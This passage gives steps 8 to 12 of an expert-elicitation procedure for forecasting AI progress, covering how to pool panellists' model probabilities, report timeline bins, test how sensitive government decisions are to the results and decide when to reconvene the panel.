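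8. Publish an equally weighted linear pool immediately, since the last seed answers may take months to arrive. When they do, calculate performance weights and use them to combine the estimates under each model. For each model, include only panellists who gave it a probability of at least 20%, because someone who rejects a model may not have thought carefully about what it implies. Go back to equal weights if the performance weights fail on families of seeds that the analyst held back.

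9. Average the panellists' model probabilities with equal weights, and use the averages to combine the models in a linear pool. Don't average quantiles.

10. Publish the result for each model beside the pool, along with every panellist's anonymous distribution and reasons. Report the chances of less than 2 years, 2 to 8 years, more than 8 years and never, so that nobody has to rely on the median. Show how the pool changes when each profession is left out.

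11. For each major decision, calculate how much weight a government would have to give the fast model before its best choice changed.

12. Update the model probabilities when a question from step 6 resolves, using the likelihoods that the panel recorded. Reconvene the panel if evaluators confirm that AI does all of a company's research, or if evidence appears that none of the models allowed for.
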